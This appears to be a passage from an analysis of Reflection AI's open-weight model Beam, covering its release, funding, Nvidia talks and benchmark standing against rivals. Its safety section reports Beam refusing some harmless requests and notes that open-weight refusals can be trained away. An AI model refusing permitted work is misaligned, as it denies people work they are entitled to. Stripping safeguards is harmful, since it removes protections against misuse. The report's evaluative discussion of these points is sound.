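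| Recipes for fine-tuning, and tools for testing the result | Released October 16, 2026 |
| Configurations and code for running Beam efficiently | Released October 16, 2026 |
| Small "drafter" model that speeds up Beam's answers | Released October 16, 2026 |
| Technical report with safety results | Released November 2026 |
| Recipes for self-distillation | Promised in October |
| Reflection's safety benchmark | Promised in November |
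| Training data and full training pipeline | Kept private |

The drafter has about 2 billion parameters. It quickly predicts the next few tokens, and Beam checks them, which takes less time than generating every token itself.

This release is generous for an open-weight model and matches what Reflection promised in 2025. The technical report is detailed enough to be useful to other laboratories. It gives the share of each kind of training text and, to nine significant figures, the peak learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model.

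But outsiders can't search Beam's training data for benchmark questions, as they can with OLMo 3. Reflection itself checked the tasks for the later stages of training. It broke each text into overlapping strings of seven characters and removed tasks that shared too many strings with a test question. The researchers acknowledge that paraphrased and translated questions can escape this check.

### Safety documentation

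Reflection had promised the technical report for October but published it in November, at least two weeks after the weights. The company rates Beam's risk as "Limited" in biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. Under its own safety framework, that means Beam does not materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models.

Beam showed dangerous knowledge despite its "Limited" rating. On a test about laboratory work with human pathogens, it answered 61% of questions correctly, the highest score among 13 open models, although four others were within a percentage point. A score of 31% was enough to beat the median expert. Beam came eleventh on a practical task in designing DNA fragments. The rating also has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing open models.

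To make Beam refuse harmful requests, Reflection trained a separate safety version and combined it with the version trained for technical work. In the company's own conversational tests, the finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection found that a larger safety version refused far fewer harmless requests but did slightly worse on harmful ones.

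Before Beam's release, the company Gray Swan also tested its resistance to manipulation, and another company, Irregular, tested its hacking ability. Outside tests are welcome, but users can train the refusals away, as with any open-weight model. The tools for testing a customised model can show whether its safeguards have weakened, but this helps only people who want to keep the safeguards.

### Money, computing power and customers

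Reflection's valuation rose before Beam, while the company still had no public model. According to FutureSearch, it raised more money in March 2026 at a valuation of $25 billion, not counting the new investment. That was about three times the October figure. Its staff had grown from about 60 the previous autumn to around 230.

Reflection has committed much of its money to computing. In June it signed a $6.3 billion deal with SpaceX for access to GB300 chips at the Colossus 2 data centre, and in July it added a $1 billion deal with the cloud company Nebius. FutureSearch estimates that the SpaceX deal costs roughly $150 million a month. At that rate the deal would last three and a half years, and the $2 billion Reflection raised in 2025 would cover only about 13 months. But Reflection can end the lease with 90 days' notice, so it is committed to about $450 million at any one time. SpaceX can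 also take back the chips with the same notice.

Reflection's revenue is less clear. In May, five months before it announced Beam, Reflection entered partnerships to supply models to the US Department of Energy and Department of War. Forlini gives no value for either, so the partnerships are better evidence of official interest than of revenue. In November Reflection began offering Laser, a tool that looks for weaknesses in a customer's computer systems by trying to break in, according to Dynamic Business' *Reflection AI launches autonomous penetration testing tool*. Only vetted security teams can use it. This restricted service gives Reflection something to sell that customers can't simply download.

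Reflection may not remain independent. The Financial Times reported on October 10 that Nvidia was in early talks to invest more in the company or buy it, according to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026). Another option was an "acqui-hire", in which Nvidia would hire the staff and license the technology without buying the whole business. Constantin (2026) points out in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* that this could avoid a lengthy review. The Chinese outlet TMTPost reported in *英伟达据悉洽谈追加投资或收购AI初创公司Reflection AI* that a deal could come within weeks but that the talks might also collapse. On November 30, Mark (2026) still described the talks as early in *NVIDIA reportedly in talks for a bigger Reflection AI deal*. Existing copies of Beam would keep working after a takeover, but Nvidia, which already makes the Nemotron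 models, would decide whether Reflection's team trained another model.

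## How does Reflection's Beam compare with its American and Chinese rivals?

Reflection raised $2 billion in 2025 to build a large open-weight model, which few American companies then offered. By the time Reflection released Beam's weights, Nvidia, Meta, Arcee and Thinking Machines had all released such models, and Amazon followed less than seven weeks later. Beam is faster and uses fewer tokens than most of its rivals, but the best American and Chinese models are far more capable.

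### The other American entrants

Nvidia's Nemotron models were the leading American open-weight models for part of 2026. Nemotron 3 Ultra, announced on May 31, has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced*, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated it the most intelligent American open-weight model at the time. Nvidia earns its money from chips, and Lambert (2026) said in *Podcast #21* that the company is trying to "commoditize" open models, which would make them cheap and plentiful and leave the profit with hardware sellers.

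Arcee is a much smaller company. It trained Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model, for about $20 million, and released a reasoning version under Apache 2.0. Data Phoenix described the intended users as developers who want neither Chinese nor closed models. According to OpenRouter's data, an early version became the most used open model in the United States for OpenClaw, a popular tool for running AI agents.

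Thinking Machines, the startup of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, already had a model called Inkling when Reflection announced Beam. On November 5, it released Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. The company also sells a fine-tuning service, so it benefits when customers want to adapt a model.

Faisal (2026) reported in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* that Amazon released Ergo on December 1, with 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active. Amazon had shut its main AI laboratory in July, and Florian Brand, Lambert's co-host, said that nobody expected another model from it. Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* that Amazon's customers had been asking for an open-weight model from an American provider. Amazon also rents out access to Ergo on its own chips, at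 $1 per million tokens read and $3 per million written. That is less than hosts charged for Muse Spark Open at its launch, although Ergo uses more parameters for each token.

### Scores on one version of the index

Published scores for Beam conflict because Artificial Analysis changed its index. In October FutureSearch gave Beam a score of 30, tenth among open-weight models, with MiMo-V2.6-Pro from the Chinese company Xiaomi first at 46. On version 5 of the index, Beam scores 18 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores 30. Ergo's score of 38 is also from version 5, so comparing it with Beam's old 30 makes the gap look like 8 points when it is 20.

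Version 5 groups nine tests into four areas and gives each area equal weight in the average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the areas as knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The scores below come from Artificial Analysis' comparison of open-weight models, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, as it stood on November 22, 2026. Ergo came out later, so its score is the approximate one Lambert quoted on December 2.

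| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Score, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 46 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | about 38 |
| Hy4 | Tencent, China | 774 billion | 50 billion | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 552 billion | 16 billion | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 753 billion | 40 billion | 32 |
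| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines, US | 594 billion | 17 billion | 31 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba, China | 27 billion | 27 billion | 20 |
| Beam | Reflection, US | 501 billion | 23 billion | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia, US | 120 billion | 12 billion | 14 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 816 billion | 42 billion | Not listed |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | Not listed |
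| OLMo 3 32B | Ai2, US | 32 billion | 32 billion | Not listed |

Beam's size doesn't explain its low score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Inkling 2 Small are only slightly larger, use fewer parameters for each token, and score 13 to 15 points higher. Qwen3.8 27B also scores two points higher than Beam, and it's small enough that Artificial Analysis (2026) ran it on a laptop.

Beam was never the leading open-weight model, even among American ones, and the American lead changed quickly. Artificial Analysis named Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the top American open-weight model on October 15, the same day Meta released Muse Spark Open. Lambert then regarded Inkling 2 Small as the leader until Ergo appeared.

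Alongside Ergo's launch, Amazon (2026) published a wider comparison that includes Muse Spark Open. Amazon is a competitor and ran many of the tests itself. But its result for Beam on the software engineering test DeepSWE, 42%, is close to the 41% Reflection reported, so Amazon doesn't seem to have understated Beam's performance there. The closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 are included for reference.

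| Test | Beam | Muse Spark Open | Ergo | GPT-5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 42.0 | 56.6 | 74.2 | 69.2 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 4.5 | 5.1 | 46.2 | 13.1 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (research tasks) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 21.3 | 6.3 | 61.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 48.5 | 49.7 | 70.0 | 47.3 | 69.5 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private coding tasks) | 26.4 | 28.1 | 65.4 | 55.3 | 85.3 |

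Beam scores within two points of Meta's Muse Spark Open on four of the five tests, with a little over half as many active parameters. On the hardest of these tests, the scores are close partly because both models fail almost everything. Meta's model is well ahead on the fifth test, DeepSWE.

### How far behind the frontier?

A score on its own doesn't convey much to someone who hasn't followed the index. A more intuitive measure is time:

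lag = date the open weights came out − date of the first public closed model with an equal or higher score

Raschka (2026) did this calculation in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* with another Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method for fairly comparing people who took different exams, so it can place models from 2024 and 2026 on one scale even though they were given different tests.

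Ergo scores 323 on this scale. Claude Fable 5, the first public closed model to reach that score, came out 175 days before Ergo's weights, a lag of just under six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on November 4.

A model's lag at release is fixed, but its current lag behind the frontier grows each day until a newer model replaces it. By December 3, 2026, Ergo was 177 days behind and Kimi 93, which put the best American open-weight model about three months behind the best Chinese one. By this measure, Ergo was also further from the frontier than Meta's Llama 3.1 had been in July 2024, when it was 71 days behind.

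Raschka doesn't estimate how far Beam lags behind closed models, but Amazon's results set a minimum. GPT-5.5 was available by April 30, 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) called it the leading closed model. Beam's weights came out 169 days later. Beam scored below GPT-5.5 on 11 of the 12 tests in Amazon's comparison, so on each of those 11 it was at least five and a half months behind at release. The lag could be much longer, because an older closed model may have reached Beam's score before GPT-5.5 did.

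The minimum doesn't apply to AutomationBench-AA, where Beam narrowly beat GPT-5.5. Ergo's results vary even more by test. On DeepSWE it beat Opus 5.5, a current closed model, which would suggest almost no lag, but on Amazon's private coding tasks it was 20 points behind Opus 5.5.

One likely reason is that developers can practise for public tests, and sometimes train on the questions by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into an index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. These estimates all describe the best open models, most of them Chinese, so they understate how far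 behind Beam is.

Private tests aren't neutral either. Amazon drew its test tasks from its own businesses, and Ergo beat every other open model on them, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, which usually beats Ergo on public tests. Amazon kept the tasks out of Ergo's training, but it still built Ergo for the kind of work it knows best.

### Beam's efficiency and use

Independent measurements support Reflection's main selling point. In early December, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* listed Beam as having the third-shortest time per task of the open and closed models it compared. The two faster models were OpenAI models on their lowest effort settings.

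Some of that speed comes from the hosting companies' hardware, but Beam also writes fewer tokens per task than several rivals. Artificial Analysis calculates time per task by dividing the tokens a model writes by its output speed, so multiplying time by speed gives the number of tokens. In November, Beam took 1.9 minutes per task at 295 tokens a second, or about 34,000 tokens. The same calculation gives roughly 71,000 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 139,000 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 150,000 for Inkling 2 Small.

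Those three models also solve far more tasks, and a model that fails quickly will look efficient because it writes fewer tokens. A fairer comparison is with K2 Horizon, from the Institute of Foundation Models, a research group at a university in Abu Dhabi. K2 Horizon matches Beam's score of 18 and its 23 billion active parameters, but it wrote about 63,000 tokens per task, nearly twice as many as Beam. Qwen3.8 27B scored two points higher than Beam but wrote about 111,000 tokens per task. By Reflection's own method, which multiplies tokens by active parameters, Qwen needed nearly four times as much computing per task as Beam. But at one byte per parameter, Qwen needs only about 27 gigabytes of memory, while Beam needs 501. Beam's lower computing per task is therefore most useful to a company that runs many tasks on large servers.

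The evidence on adoption is thin. Lambert and Brand's last download counts date from May, before Beam existed. The number of companies that host a model is a rough substitute, since hosts tend to offer what customers ask for. Artificial Analysis listed five hosts for Beam in November, compared with 19 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 27 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 29 for GLM-5.3. Inkling 2 Small had four, but it had been out for less than three weeks. Beam's licence lets any company host it for free, so the terms can't explain why so few do.

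An Interconnects episode carried by PodRocket had predicted that an American model with a truly permissive licence would find many users if its scores were in the right range, and gave gpt-oss, Nemotron 3 and Google's Gemma 4 as examples. It also warned that Reflection and Thinking Machines could wait too long. Beam is American and has such a licence, but several models of its size already scored much higher when it was released.

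### What is still missing

Reflection's case for Beam is that buyers can own it. Laskin told Constantin that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open". Amazon makes nearly the same argument for Ergo, which is a problem for Reflection because a buyer who wants to own an American model can now choose a much stronger one. For that buyer, Beam's remaining advantages are its lower running costs and simpler licence.

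Since 2025, Lambert has wanted an American open lab with the resources to compete at the frontier. He called Ergo the best an American open-weight model had been "in a while", but it is still about six months behind the closed models and comes from a company whose main business is cloud computing.

Beam's results fit fairly well with Dylan Patel's explanation that talent is scarcer than money. FutureSearch estimates that Reflection has raised about $4.6 billion. Reflection also had computing power on the scale the ATOM essay called for, but Beam still finished well behind Inkling 2 Small.

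But Reflection also had little time. Its SpaceX chips became available only in June, and the first stage of Beam's training lasted less than four weeks. Beam alone therefore can't show whether the team or the lack of time explains why it is behind. FutureSearch cites a report in The Information that a larger model was due in early 2027. If that model is still far behind after a longer run on the same hardware, it will be much harder to blame anything but the team.

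FutureSearch first gave Reflection an 11% chance of having the top open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index at any time before 2028. It later lowered this to 8%, noting that Beam would need about 2.6 times its score to match Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap looks wider mainly because Kimi raised the top score substantially, not because the index changed. Beam was 16 points behind MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the old version of the index and 12 points behind it on the new one.

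FutureSearch gives Reflection an 8% chance, which may seem high given Beam's position, because first place changes hands every month or two, Reflection needs to hold it only briefly, and the company has rented enough computing power for a much larger model. China might also restrict the export of its best weights, which would lower the score Reflection has to beat.

Reflection may find revenue harder to get than chips or researchers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, and predicts that they will gain most in repetitive automation. That is encouraging for Beam, whose best result against closed models came on a test of business automation. But FutureSearch's median forecast is that Reflection's annualized revenue will be $60 million by the end of 2027, while its SpaceX chips cost more than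 $120 million a month.

### Revenue-gated licences and Nvidia's money

Other companies have tried to solve the revenue problem through their licences. Ergo has what Brand called the "more and more common revenue-sharing license" and an acceptable-use policy. Muse Spark Open also requires larger hosting businesses to make a deal with its developer. Two of the strongest American open models therefore have more restrictions than Beam, gpt-oss, Trinity or OLMo, and the complaint about American licences that helped Qwen and DeepSeek in 2025 applies again.

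Ergo's terms mainly affect independent hosts, which compete with Amazon's own service. Lambert doesn't know whether revenue sharing is earning the labs much, but he considers this crucial to whether the releases will continue. If it is, a somewhat less open licence could fund a more dependable supply of models. Reflection earns no such income under Beam's licence, however many companies sell access to the model.

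Hardly any of these developers publish enough for outsiders to repeat the training. In August, Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Reflection keeps Beam's training data private, which is normal among such releases.

Reflection depends on Nvidia, which is a large investor, makes the chips Beam was trained on, and may buy the company. Nvidia also competes with Beam through Nemotron and pays for about half of the grant that supports Ai2's open models. Its chip sales give it a good reason to keep paying, but if it stopped, Reflection and Ai2, two of the more open American efforts, would lose support at the same time, as would Nemotron. Amazon depends less on Nvidia because it runs Ergo on its own chips.

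A takeover would also make Reflection's progress harder to judge. FutureSearch points out that Reflection's next model might be released under Nvidia's name, which would count as a failure in the forecast even if the model reached first place.

### Did Reflection prompt its rivals?

The timing is little evidence that Beam prompted other American companies to release their models. Nemotron 3 Ultra, Trinity and the first Inkling all came out before it. In August, two months before Reflection announced Beam, Meta had promised to open Muse Spark 1.2. Meta may have chosen October 15 in order to release its model a day before Beam's weights, but a one-day gap is weak evidence of that.

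Ergo is the only major American release here that clearly came more than a few weeks after Beam, but Amazon could not have built a model of that size in response. Faisal reports that Amazon formed the team 11 months before the launch, around January 2026. That was after Reflection's $2 billion round, so the funding could have influenced Amazon even though Beam didn't. According to Lambert, Amazon's chief executive explained the decision to investors by saying that customers wanted control over a good open model and worried about long-term dependence on China. Reflection's investors were betting on the same demand, which is enough to explain why both companies released a model within two months of each other.
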